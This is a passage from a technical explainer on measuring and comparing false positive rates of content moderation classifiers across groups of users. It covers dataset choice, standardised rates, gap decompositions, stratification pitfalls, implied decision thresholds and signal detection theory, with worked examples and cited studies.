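Most published false positive rates for moderation systems come from research datasets, where difficult posts are far more common than on a platform. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains why. A random sample represents the platform faithfully, but less than 3% of tweets are hateful, so annotators would spend most of their time on harmless ones. Researchers therefore often search for posts that contain known hate words and label a sample of the results. The harmless posts they find this way also contain those words, perhaps because the writers are quoting, reclaiming or joking about them.

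On a dataset where 80% of the benign posts were borderline, the classifier in the two-group example would have an FPR of 8%, compared with 1.0% for group A and 0.2% for group B.

Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five commercial services shows how much the choice of dataset matters. These are the overall FPRs:

| Service | ToxiGen (machine-written, implicit hate) | Civil Comments (long comments) | SBIC (implicit hate and stereotypes) | HateXplain (short posts, explicit hate) |
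|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 32.0% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 21.8% | 42.3% |

Perspective, the comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, had an FPR 35 times as high on HateXplain as on ToxiGen. It had the lowest FPR of the five services on only two of the four datasets, so the ranking also depends on the data. Hartmann and colleagues balanced each dataset so that half the posts were hateful or toxic, but this does not explain the high rates, because adding violating posts leaves the FPR unchanged. The rates depend on the kind of benign posts in each dataset and on the dataset's definition of hate, which may not match what a service tries to detect.

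Rates on ordinary traffic are much lower. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) reports false positive rates of 0.118% and 0.093% for two arrangements of filters for AI responses, tested on 150,454 real inputs from two days of use. Meta's figure for content wrongly removed from Facebook and Instagram is similar, at less than 0.1%. The rates in Hartmann and colleagues' audit were between ten and several hundred times as high. The systems and thresholds differ, so the comparison does not show exactly how much the datasets inflate the FPR. Privacy rules also kept people from reading the 150,454 inputs, so an automatic grader supplied the labels.

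*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* warns against projecting rates from datasets rich in harmful content onto real traffic. It finds that the arrangement that performed better on those datasets also produced fewer false positives in actual use, although the difference was much smaller. Such a dataset can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a system, but it doesn't show how often either will make mistakes on real traffic.

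Precision tends to be lower on ordinary traffic because violations are rare. Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate speech models on random tweets in eight languages and from four English-speaking countries. Average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. In most of the samples, flagging the highest-scoring 1% of tweets caught 20–40% of the hateful ones. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, the FPR would be less than 0.9%, but 72–86% of the flagged tweets would not be hateful.

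The random tweets are also rare evidence of how posts differ between groups of speakers. Offensive tweets that did not count as hate speech were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French, and 19 times as common in Portuguese. They made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample, and a larger share where that ratio was higher. The ratios suggest that the borderline share of benign posts could differ considerably between languages, although they do not give that share.

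A company can end up with two very different samples of its own platform, as Twitter did. Yee and colleagues describe a set of 128,068 tweets, 30% of them abusive, that were chosen mainly for their high abuse scores or high chance of being reported. In a second set of 386,590, chosen at random but weighted by views, 2% were abusive. An FPR calculated from the two sets combined, without weights, would not represent either the platform as a whole or its difficult posts. Even on its own, the second set would give a rate per view rather than per post. On a platform that removes posts, sampling by views could also undercount false positives, since removed posts stop collecting views.

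### What an audit should state

Beutel and colleagues conclude that an FPR is meaningful only for a particular distribution of data. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, likewise argue that auditors should document their choices so that others can interpret the results. For an FPR, readers need to know at least:

- **The system:** its version, the decision threshold, and whether the rate covers the classifier alone or also human review and appeals.
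- **The posts:** the platform, dates and languages, whether the auditor collected posts before or after moderation, and whether the rate is per post or per view.
- **The sample:** how the auditor chose posts, the size of each band and the weights.
- **The labels:** the rule reviewers applied, whether they could see the classifier's decision, and how often they agreed about removed posts in each group.
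- **The groups:** whether they are authors, targets or subjects, how the auditor identified them, and how often that method is wrong.
- **The counts:** the number of benign posts, errors and authors in each group, with an interval that allows for repeated posts.
- **The purpose:** whether the auditor set out to test a particular difference or found it after comparing many groups. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations of this kind exploratory, which means that they can suggest a disparity but not conclusively establish one.

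## Comparing similar posts by stratifying and reweighting

An auditor with labelled benign posts from each group can sort the posts into kinds, compare how often the classifier flags each kind in each group, and then average these flag rates, giving each kind the same weight in both groups. The result is a standardised rate, the FPR a group would have if its benign posts had that common mix. Demographers adjust for age in the same way when they compare death rates in a town full of students and a town full of pensioners.

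### Calculating a standardised rate

Statisticians call the kinds strata. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the strata, such as obvious and borderline posts, before looking at the results.
2. Sort each group's benign posts into the strata and calculate what share of each stratum the classifier flagged, applying any sampling weights.
3. Choose a reference mix, which gives each stratum a share, with the shares adding up to one.
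4. Multiply each group's flag rates by the reference shares and add up the results.

If *r*<sub>k</sub> is the reference share of kind *k*, and *f*<sub>gk</sub> is again the fraction of group *g*'s posts of that kind that the classifier flags, then:

Standardised rate<sub>g</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *r*<sub>k</sub> × *f*<sub>gk</sub>

The ordinary FPR has the same form but uses each group's own shares *w*<sub>gk</sub>. The table applies the formula to the two-group example with harsher treatment, where borderline posts make up 10% of group A's benign posts and 2% of group B's.

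| | Borderline posts flagged | Obvious posts flagged | Raw FPR | On A's mix | On B's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Group B | 30% | 0% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 0.6% |

When both groups are reweighted to either common mix of posts, group B's false positive rate is three times group A's, the same ratio as for their borderline posts. The raw rates instead make group A look worse off.

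The size of the gap still depends on the reference mix: it is 2 percentage points on A's mix and 0.4 on B's. An auditor could also pool both groups' posts, of which one in 30 is borderline, and get false positive rates of 0.33% for group A and 1.0% for group B. The ratio of the two rates stays at three across these mixes only because all the errors fall in one stratum.

Suppose the classifier also flagged 1% of group A's obvious posts because they contain an identity word. Group B would then have the higher rate on A's mix (3.0% against 1.9%), and group A would have the higher rate on B's mix (1.2% against 0.6%). The classifier would flag obvious posts more often when they come from group A and borderline posts more often when they come from group B, and no single rate can show both problems. An audit should therefore publish the flag rate for each stratum alongside any standardised rate.

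### Splitting the gap into mix and treatment

The same flag rates and shares can show how much of a raw gap comes from what the groups post. For groups A and B:

FPR<sub>A</sub> − FPR<sub>B</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*w*<sub>Ak</sub> − *w*<sub>Bk</sub>) × (*f*<sub>Ak</sub> + *f*<sub>Bk</sub>)/2 + Σ<sub>k</sub> (*f*<sub>Ak</sub> − *f*<sub>Bk</sub>) × (*w*<sub>Ak</sub> + *w*<sub>Bk</sub>)/2

The first sum is the mix part. It multiplies the difference in shares by the average flag rate. The second is the treatment part, which multiplies the difference in flag rates by the average share. In the example, obvious posts contribute nothing to either sum because the classifier never flags them. For borderline posts:

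- Mix part: (10% − 2%) × 20% = +1.6 points
- Treatment part: (10% − 30%) × 6% = −1.2 points

Together they produce the raw gap of 0.4 points. If both groups had the average mix, with 6% borderline posts, group B's rate would be 1.8% and group A's 0.6%. Group A's larger share of borderline posts more than cancels this difference, so group A has the higher rate in the raw comparison.

*Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) calls the general method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Economists have long used it to study wage gaps between men and women, and they usually call the two parts "explained" and "unexplained". "Unexplained" is more cautious than "treatment", because that part also includes any difference between the groups that the strata don't capture.

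Averaging is only one way to do the split. An auditor could instead value the difference in mix at one group's flag rates:

| Flag rates used for the mix part | Mix part | Treatment part |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Group B's | +2.4 | −2.0 |
| Average of the two | +1.6 | −1.2 |

All three rows add up to 0.4 and have the same signs, but the signs won't always match. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested how often the choice of reference group reverses a conclusion. They built 139 subsets of hospital records from intensive care patients and, in each, split the gap between men's and women's death rates into two parts. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a much more flexible pretrained model, this happened in 76. Many of these reversals could be noise, but 2 of the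 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level.

In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference group, those differences reduced the gap by 0.7 points, though this was not significantly different from zero. A doctor who read only the first result would conclude that the men had arrived sicker.

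Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to always report both versions, and they object to averaging them when the signs differ. In the example with the identity word, the treatment part is −1.1 points on A's mix and +0.6 on B's. The average is about −0.3, which would make the classifier look slightly harsher on group B and hide the wrongly flagged greetings in group A.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding why a model performs worse in a new setting than in its original one. SHIFT splits the change into a part due to different cases and a part due to different outcomes for similar cases, then searches for subgroups in which either part is large. An expert has to decide in advance how small a subgroup, and how small a change, is worth reporting. SHIFT compares settings rather than demographic groups, but the same search could help an auditor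 who finds almost no overall difference in how similar posts are treated, since harsh treatment of a rare kind of post may barely change the average.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) splits a gap in the FPR or another error rate among individual features using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a total among contributors. If an auditor learned that one word accounted for most of a gap, they would still need to find out whether one group uses the word more often or the classifier treats it differently in that group's posts.

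### Google's conditional equality

In a 2019 study, Beutel and colleagues at Google applied this idea to a working product. Its classifier predicted whether items broke a product policy, and Google acted against those that scored above a threshold. For each of two sensitive groups, which the paper does not name, the researchers compared the FPR on the group's items with the FPR on everyone else's. With the original model, a simple linear one, the ratio was 5.3 for Group 1 and 2.18 for Group 2.

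Beutel and colleagues then checked whether the groups' benign items were alike. The items differed in what people used them for and in their intended audience, and the sensitive group had relatively more benign items close to the policy threshold. These real data have the same pattern as the two-group example, where group A has more borderline posts.

Their response was a standard they call conditional equality of opportunity. Benign items that share the same value of some chosen feature should be equally likely to face action in both groups. If *f*<sub>1k</sub> and *f*<sub>0k</sub> are the two groups' flag rates for benign items with value *k*, the size of a violation is:

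Gap = Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> × (*f*<sub>1k</sub> − *f*<sub>0k</sub>)

The weights *p*<sub>k</sub> are the reference mix. Beutel and colleagues suggest equal weights unless there is a strong reason to choose others. When a group's items are concentrated in a few strata, they suggest using that group's own distribution, which better reflects what its members experience. The choice greatly affects the rates when most posts are harmless. In the two-group example, equal weights would make greetings and borderline posts half of the mix each, giving rates of 5% for group A and 15% for group B. On group B's own mix, the rates are 0.2% and 0.6%. The ratio is three in both cases, but 15% is higher than any user's actual chance of losing a typical benign post.

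Beutel and colleagues chose the average human rating as the feature. Several raters scored each item between 0 and 1, and an item counted as benign if its average was below the threshold. They interpret the average as a measure of how difficult an item is, since a model's mistake is more understandable when people are unsure whether the item breaks the policy. They considered matching on use case instead, but that would allow a high error rate for one use case as long as it was equally high for every group, even if one group relied on that use case much more than others.

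The FPR rose with the average rating, as expected. Among items with similar ratings, there was still a gap between the sensitive group and everyone else, so the difference in the mix of ratings explained only part of the overall gap.

The paper does not establish how large that part was. When it turns to improving the model, it gives the original ratios as 2.62 and 1.76, not 5.3 and 2.18. The lower figures may be the ones adjusted for ratings, which would mean that adjustment halved Group 1's ratio, but Beutel and colleagues do not say which metric they used for either pair, and they refer to the same charts for both. The charts have no values on their vertical axes because Google considered them sensitive. The paper also gives Group 2's ratio after the first improvement as 1.25 in one place and 1.37 in another. The case is good evidence that groups on a real service can differ in their share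 of near-threshold items, but it does not show how much of a typical gap this difference accounts for.

It also shows why a ratio should not be the only target. Replacing the linear model with a small neural network lowered Group 1's ratio from 2.62 to 1.44 and also lowered its FPR. Group 2's ratio fell too, but FPR rose both for the group and for everyone outside it.

### Weighting instead of sorting

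Sorting posts into strata becomes impractical when an auditor wants to match on many features at once. Pfohl and colleagues use weights instead. Let *V* stand for whatever the auditor wants to hold constant. For each group *a*, the auditor:

1. trains a model to estimate P(*A* = *a* | *V*), the probability that a post with a given *V* comes from group *a*
2. gives every post in the whole population a weight proportional to that probability, so that the weighted population has the same distribution of *V* as the group
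3. calculates the FPR, or another metric, on the weighted population, which gives *M*<sub>a</sub>
4. subtracts this from the group's own unweighted figure, which gives *T*<sub>a</sub>.

If *T*<sub>a</sub> differs from zero by more than would be expected by chance, differences in *V* do not fully explain why the group's figure differs from the population's.

In the example, group B wrote half of the benign borderline posts and 49,000 of the 58,000 benign obvious ones, so its weights are 0.5 for borderline posts and 0.84 for obvious ones. The weighted population has 2% borderline posts, just as group B does. The classifier flags 400 of the 2,000 borderline posts in the population, or 20%, so *M*<sub>B</sub> is 0.4% and *T*<sub>B</sub> is +0.2 points. For group A, *M*<sub>A</sub> is 2.0% and *T*<sub>A</sub> is −1.0 point.

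The signs are right, since group B does worse than a population with its own mix and group A does better. But the sizes are too small, because each group is part of the population it is compared with. Group B's rate is 0.4 points above what group A's would be on the same mix, which is twice *T*<sub>B</sub>. The understatement would be especially large for a group that wrote nearly all the posts on a platform, because it would mostly be compared with itself.

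What the test shows depends on *V*:

| Controlling for | *T*<sub>a</sub> should be zero for every group if |
|---|---|
| Features of the post | the classifier ignores the author's group, and posts with the same features are equally likely to break the rule in every group (covariate shift) |
| Label | violating posts get the same distribution of scores in every group, and so do benign posts, as happens with a group-blind classifier under label shift |
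| Score | posts with the same score are equally likely to break the rule in every group |

Controlling for the label alone does not change an FPR, which already covers only benign posts, so *T*<sub>a</sub> is the raw gap between the group's FPR and the population's.

A group-blind classifier gives posts with identical features identical scores. If *V* contains everything the classifier uses, the test therefore can't detect that the classifier mistakes a group's dialect for abuse, though it can still detect that the same text breaks the rule more often in one group. To detect the dialect error, an auditor needs to match posts on something that is neither an input to the classifier nor its output, such as an expert's judgement of how close each post is to breaking the rule.

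Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on their two census tasks, predicting income and public health insurance. In the income data, which covered about 950,000 Californians, the share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. Controlling for features such as age, education and occupation explained more of the performance differences between groups for income than for insurance.

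Controlling for the score showed that the same score meant different risks for nearly all groups in the insurance task. In the income task, this was true mainly for a combined group of Native American and Pacific Islander people, who made up less than 1% of the data. Giving the model people's race and ethnicity did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest the shared model may have fitted this combined group poorly because the group was so small.

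### Strata that are too coarse or too fine

The threefold difference in the running example shows harsher treatment only if "borderline" means the same thing in both groups. Suppose there are two kinds of borderline post, and the classifier flags 5% of mildly heated posts and 45% of angry quotations of slurs, regardless of who writes them.

| | Mildly heated | Angry quotations | Flagged | Share of borderline posts flagged |
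|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 875 | 125 | 100 | 10% |
| Group B | 375 | 625 | 300 | 30% |

The flag rates are still 10% and 30%, but now the classifier treats both groups identically. The gap arises because the two groups have different mixes of posts within the stratum, which is the same problem that stratifying was meant to fix.

Research on dialect shows how this limits what an auditor can conclude from real posts. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and ran them on tweets from users whose language was typical of black or white Americans. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second's. But a reclaimed slur appeared in 2.25% of the first group's tweets, 15 times the rate in the second's, and a common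 sexist insult appeared more than three times as often.

When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word, most of the disparities shrank but did not disappear. Even if the classifier had flagged every tweet containing either of the two words and no others, the difference in how often the groups used them would have produced a gap of only about 3 points, not 11. The remaining gap may reflect bias, or other differences in what people wrote. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison covered all flagged tweets, not just false positives.

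Finer strata reduce this problem but can create the opposite one. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes how adjusting for irrelevant factors can hide discrimination, which it calls included-variable bias. For example, in the American court case Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the company required a high school diploma for jobs that people without one could do well, and the requirement excluded far more black applicants than white ones. An analyst who compared only applicants with the same education would have found no disparity, because that comparison adjusts for the unfair requirement.

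A moderation audit can make the same mistake. Suppose a classifier removes every post that contains a certain reclaimed word, the word is nearly always harmless, and members of group B write 95% of the posts that use it. If the auditor puts posts with the word in their own stratum, the flag rate there is 100% for both groups, and the auditor finds equal treatment. If the auditor instead sorts posts by how close they come to breaking the rule, most of these posts fall in the same stratum as greetings and other obviously benign posts, where group B's flag rate is much higher than group A's.

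The paper's remedy is to adjust for risk alone. The analyst uses all available information to estimate each case's risk, compares decisions among cases with similar risk, and then checks how much the result would change if the estimates were somewhat wrong. An analysis of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City using this method found that traditional tests can substantially underestimate disparities. For moderation, this suggests stratifying posts by how likely they are to break the rule, and leaving out topic, dialect and vocabulary unless they bear on that likelihood.

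Topic is a particularly risky variable to match on. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) identified two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of which was strongly associated with African American English. Matching on that topic would come close to matching on dialect, and therefore on the group itself.

The mix of posts can also result from past treatment. Beutel and colleagues point out that the items on a service depend on how well the system worked before, so uses it supported badly may be rare in the data. If a platform had wrongly removed a group's political posts for years, many members might have stopped writing them. A standardised rate based on the group's current mix would give those posts very little weight.

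### Strata that carry the bias

Sorting posts by average human rating, as Google did, assumes that raters judge both groups' posts equally well, and there is good evidence that they may not. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet in African American English offensive when they knew its dialect. The text was the same, so the extra offensive ratings must have come from annotators misreading it. Sabadin and colleagues also cite research from 2022 in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

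This can make a biased classifier pass the audit. Suppose 1,000 of group B's obviously benign posts are friendly banter in a dialect that raters misread and score as borderline. The classifier learned from similar ratings and flags 10% of these posts, the same share as for other borderline posts. It never flags group A's friendly banter.

| Who sorted group B's posts | Borderline posts flagged | Obvious posts flagged |
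|---|---|---|
| Raters who misread the dialect | 200 of 2,000, 10% | 0 of 48,000, 0% |
| Raters who know the dialect | 100 of 1,000, 10% | 100 of 49,000, 0.2% |

With the first set of raters, group B's flag rates match group A's. With the second set, the auditor can see that the classifier wrongly removes 100 friendly posts from group B and none from group A. Raters who misjudge a dialect can therefore hide unfair treatment even when they correctly label all these posts benign, because their scores put the posts in the wrong stratum.

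Even a very accurate model for sorting posts into strata can distort the comparison by putting greetings back into it. Suppose the model mistakes 2% of obviously benign posts for borderline ones. This adds 180 greetings to group A's borderline stratum and 980 to group B's, because group B writes many more of them. The flag rates in that stratum become 8.5% for group A and 15% for group B, so a threefold difference now looks less than twofold. If the audited classifier had treated both groups equally, group A's flag rate would appear about 1.7 times as high as group B's.

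*Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) shows how large such errors can get. Precision here is the share of posts the tool calls borderline that really are, and recall is the share of borderline posts it finds. If both are at least 1 − *γ* in each group, the measured gap is wrong by at most 2*γ*. With 95% precision and recall, a gap in flag rates could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. In the paper's simulations, the error was usually much smaller when the data had even a little structure. The error also tends to cancel out when the tool is about equally precise for both groups, but in the example its precision is 85% for group A and 51% for group B.

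Guessing which group authors belong to can also distort an adjusted comparison. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) compared price gaps based on people's reported race with gaps based on a statistical guess of their race. Once the analysis controlled for other factors, using the guess overstated the gap for black customers and understated it for Asian customers.

### Too little overlap and too few posts

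Group A has a flag rate for a given kind of post only if it writes posts of that kind. If group A posts in English and group B posts in Hindi, no stratum defined by the text contains posts from both groups, so any standardised rate depends on guesswork.

Weighting does not solve this problem and can hide it. When the features reveal the group, the model in Pfohl and colleagues' first step gives the group's own posts a probability close to one and all other posts a probability close to zero. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of the group's own posts, so *T*<sub>a</sub> is close to zero however badly the classifier performs on them.

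The problem is more visible in some other weighting schemes, such as one that weights each of a group's posts by one divided by the probability that such a post comes from that group. A post with a probability of 0.1% then counts a thousand times, so a few unusual posts can decide the result. Pfohl and colleagues avoid these extreme weights and also describe a method that compares two groups only where their posts overlap. An auditor who uses this method should report what share of each group's posts falls outside the overlap, because the classifier may do the most harm on those posts.

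Even when groups overlap, strata can become too small to show a difference between them. Suppose an auditor labels 5,000 random benign posts from group B and finds 100 borderline ones, 30 of which the classifier flagged. The 95% interval for the flag rate runs from about 21% to 40%, clearly above group A's 10%. If the auditor divides the borderline posts evenly among ten topics, each stratum has ten posts. Three flagged posts in a stratum would give an interval from about 7% to 65%, which is consistent with equal treatment.

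*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) addresses this problem in a deployed system. Anterior sells software that recommends whether American health insurers should approve a treatment or send the request to a person for review. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, who work for the company, compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases under 27 sets of medical guidelines. The software makes more errors under some guidelines than others, so they used a regression model to standardise each group's error rate over the guidelines.

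Selvaraj and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than 5 percentage points would not matter, and required the whole 95% interval to fall within that range. The comparisons by sex, age and income group met this test. The comparison by race did not, because the records stated race in only 920 cases. In one analysis, the adjusted difference between white and non-white patients was 0.3 points, but the interval ran from −4.7 to +5.5. They rightly called this inconclusive. Their margin was generous, though, because the overall error rate was about 6%, so one group's error rate could have been well over 1.5 times another's and still have passed. They also counted wrongful approvals and unnecessary reviews together, which could hide a difference in either one.

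*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) also argues that passing a fairness test should require positive evidence that a gap is small. Its analysis of pricing data, including data from car insurers, illustrates how a weak test can miss a gap.

It found that all 34 insurers in its Illinois data charged $34 to $158 more a year in ZIP codes with many minority residents than in white ones of comparable risk. A standard audit would have flagged none of the insurers.

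### Poor classifiers that pass

Equal flag rates on similar posts do not mean that the classifier is accurate. If it wrongly flagged 60% of borderline posts from both groups, the groups' standardised rates would be identical whatever mix of posts was used for the weighting. Pfohl and colleagues warn that, under covariate shift, a group-blind model can fit the data arbitrarily badly and still pass a test that controls for features. Tests that control for the score have a similar weakness.

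Such errors can still fall mostly on one group. Borderline posts are five times as large a share of group A's benign posts as of group B's, so a 60% flag rate on borderline posts would flag 6% of group A's benign posts and 1.2% of group B's. The split would assign this whole gap to the mix, and the developer might conclude that nothing needed fixing. But the flag rate may be high because the developer trained the classifier on too few examples of the posts that group A's members tend to write, such as quotations of abuse they have received. Reducing mistakes on those posts would shrink the gap, even if the groups' mixes stayed the same.

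Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using controlled comparisons alongside the ordinary ones, and choosing what to control for based on knowledge of how the data arose. For an FPR, this means publishing the raw rates, the flag rates in each stratum, and the standardised rates. A high flag rate in a stratum is a reason to improve the classifier, even if the groups' rates are equal.

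## Testing whether groups face the same threshold

A standardised rate depends on the auditor's choice of strata and reference mix, and it still averages over many posts that the classifier was unlikely to flag. The main alternative to comparing error rates is to look only at posts that score at the decision threshold and measure the share that break the rule, which is called the implied threshold.

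Suppose 80% of group A's posts at the decision threshold break the rule, compared with 60% of group B's. The classifier holds group B to a stricter standard, because it removes group B's posts on weaker evidence. It would remove a post with a 70% chance of breaking the rule if a member of group B wrote it, but not if a member of group A did. Birthday greetings don't affect either percentage, because they score far below the threshold.

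### Why one threshold suits groups with different posts

Bakalar and colleagues derive this test from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let *c* be the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, so that *c* = 4 means that missing one violation is as bad as removing four benign posts. Now take a post with a probability *r* of breaking the rule. Removing it has an expected cost of 1 − *r*, because that is the chance that the post is benign. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *c* × *r*. Removal is the cheaper choice when 1 − *r* is less than *c* × *r*, which means when:

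*r* > 1/(1 + *c*)

If *c* is 4, the platform should remove posts with more than a 20% chance of breaking the rule. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Bakalar and colleagues also consider a spam filter whose designers think hiding a legitimate post is ten times as bad as showing spam, so *c* is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%.

The formula doesn't include the base rate or the benign mix because it applies to one post at a time. A post with a 30% risk has the same expected losses whether its author's group also sent a thousand greetings or none.

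The main illustration is a doctor who must decide which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor can sort patients into four levels of risk but can't tell who within each level has cancer. An untreated cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so the threshold for treatment is a 20% risk of cancer for every patient.

| Chance of cancer | Women without cancer | Women with cancer | Men without cancer | Men with cancer | Treat? |
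|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | No |
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 | No |
| 1 in 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The doctor treats men and women with the same risk in the same way, but both error rates differ between the sexes. The FNR is 22% for women (2 of 9) and 43% for men (3 of 7). The FPR is 44% for women (11 of 25) and 24% for men (6 of 25). More of the women are in the two riskiest rows.

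To bring the men's FNR closer to the women's, the doctor would have to treat men with a 1-in-6 risk. Treating all 12 of them would catch two cancers but give ten men unnecessary chemotherapy. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving unnecessary chemotherapy, the harm would be 10 and the benefit 8, so men as a group would be worse off.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same problem in the Broward County data. The 25% detention threshold in their earlier example means accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates was to replace this threshold with 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (Their text attaches these figures to the opposite groups, but this must be a slip, because they go on to describe the white threshold as too strict and the black one as too lenient.) Courts would then detain some white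 defendants whose risk did not justify it and release some black defendants whose risk did. If most violence happens within communities, much of the resulting harm would fall on other black people.

The argument for a single threshold assumes that each kind of mistake does the same harm in every group. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, *c* would be higher for them and the doctor should treat them at a lower level of risk, even though this would widen the gap in FNRs. Bakalar and colleagues want people to make such choices openly, as matters of policy. A platform that equalises error rates usually makes such a choice without noticing. It has to be more lenient with the group that posts more bullying, as if bullying by that group's members did less harm.

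The formula also works in reverse. If a system acts at an implied threshold of *r*, its decisions make sense only if the cost ratio is:

*c* = (1 − *r*)/*r*

A doctor who treated women once their cancer risk reached 1 in 4, and men once it reached 1 in 6, would be acting as if a missed cancer were three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment for women and five times as bad for men. The platform's implied thresholds are 80% for group A and 60% for group B, which give *c* values of 0.25 and 0.67. The platform therefore treats wrongly removing a post as four times as bad as missing a violation for posts by group A, and one and a half times as bad for posts by group B.

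### Estimating prevalence at the threshold

Using the same score cutoff for everyone doesn't guarantee equal implied thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with COMPAS scores for men and women. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A court that detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would therefore hold women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this.

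If scores are calibrated within each group, the implied threshold equals the decision threshold and there is nothing to estimate. Otherwise, an auditor who can see the scores can use the method that Bakalar and colleagues call prevalence at the threshold. For each group, the auditor:

1. chooses a window around the decision threshold *t*, from *t* − *d* to *t* + *d*, because hardly any post scores exactly *t*
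2. has reviewers label posts from the whole window, including those the classifier left up
3. gives each post a weight of [1 − (|*s* − *t*|/*d*)³]³, where *s* is its score, so that a post at the threshold has a weight of 1, a post halfway to the edge 0.67 and a post at the edge 0
4. fits a weighted regression line, *Y* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>(*s* − *t*), where *Y* is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't
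5. takes the intercept β<sub>0</sub>, the height of the line at *s* = *t*, as the implied threshold.

The simpler method of dividing the number of violations in the window by the number of posts usually underestimates the violation rate at the threshold. Violations are rare, so low scores are more common than high ones, and most posts in the window come from its lower half. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, the scores are calibrated, and the window runs from 0.70 to 0.90. If 3,000 posts in the lower half average 0.75 and 1,000 in the upper half average 0.85, the violation rate across the window is 77.5%, but the rate at the threshold is 80%. If a second group differed only in having 9,000 posts in the lower half, its rate across the window would be 76%. The groups would seem to face different standards only because their scores were distributed differently. This is the same problem that affects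 error rates, but on a smaller scale. The regression avoids it because its slope accounts for the lower violation rate at lower scores.

The method needs many labelled posts near the threshold. Detecting a gap as large as 80% against 60% usually takes a little over 100 per group. Measuring a gap to within 5 percentage points takes about 900 per group if around 70% of posts near the threshold break the rule. In the two-group example, the classifier removes only 400 of each group's posts in a month, and not all of those score near the threshold, so an auditor might need several months of data. A wider window would supply more posts, but the relationship between score and violation rate is less likely to be a straight line across it.

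Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, applied the same idea to an old version of InstaJob. This LinkedIn algorithm notified people about a new job if they scored above a threshold for how likely they were to apply and attract a recruiter's attention. LinkedIn could not observe how people would have responded to notifications they never received, so the window covered only the lowest tenth of scores among people notified. Within it, men had better outcomes than women with similar scores, which means InstaJob held men to a higher standard. Yu and Saint-Jacques estimated that correcting this without sending more notifications would have shifted some notifications from women to men and people of unknown gender, and improved total outcomes by almost 1%. Moderation auditors don't have the problem of missing outcomes, because a reviewer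 can label a post whether or not the classifier removed it.

### When the auditor sees only decisions

Human labellers don't produce scores, and outside auditors often can't see the scores a classifier produces. For labellers, Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1940s and 1950s to study tasks such as reading radar screens. In this theory, a labeller forms an impression of how strongly a post seems to break the rule, called the signal, and reports the post if the signal is above the labeller's personal threshold.

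The signals of benign posts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Those of violating posts follow a curve of the same width centred further to the right, at *d*′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). The larger *d*′ is, the easier it is to tell the two kinds of post apart. The FPR is the part of the benign curve above the threshold *t*, and the FNR is the part of the violating curve below it. An auditor who knows both error rates can therefore work backwards:

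*t* = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − FPR)

*d*′ = *t* − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(FNR)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*x*) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it. This *t* is a signal strength, not a probability. To turn it into an implied threshold, the auditor compares the heights of the two curves at *t*, allowing for the base rate *p*:

Implied threshold = 1 / [1 + (1 − *p*)/*p* × exp(*d*′²/2 − *t* × *d*′)]

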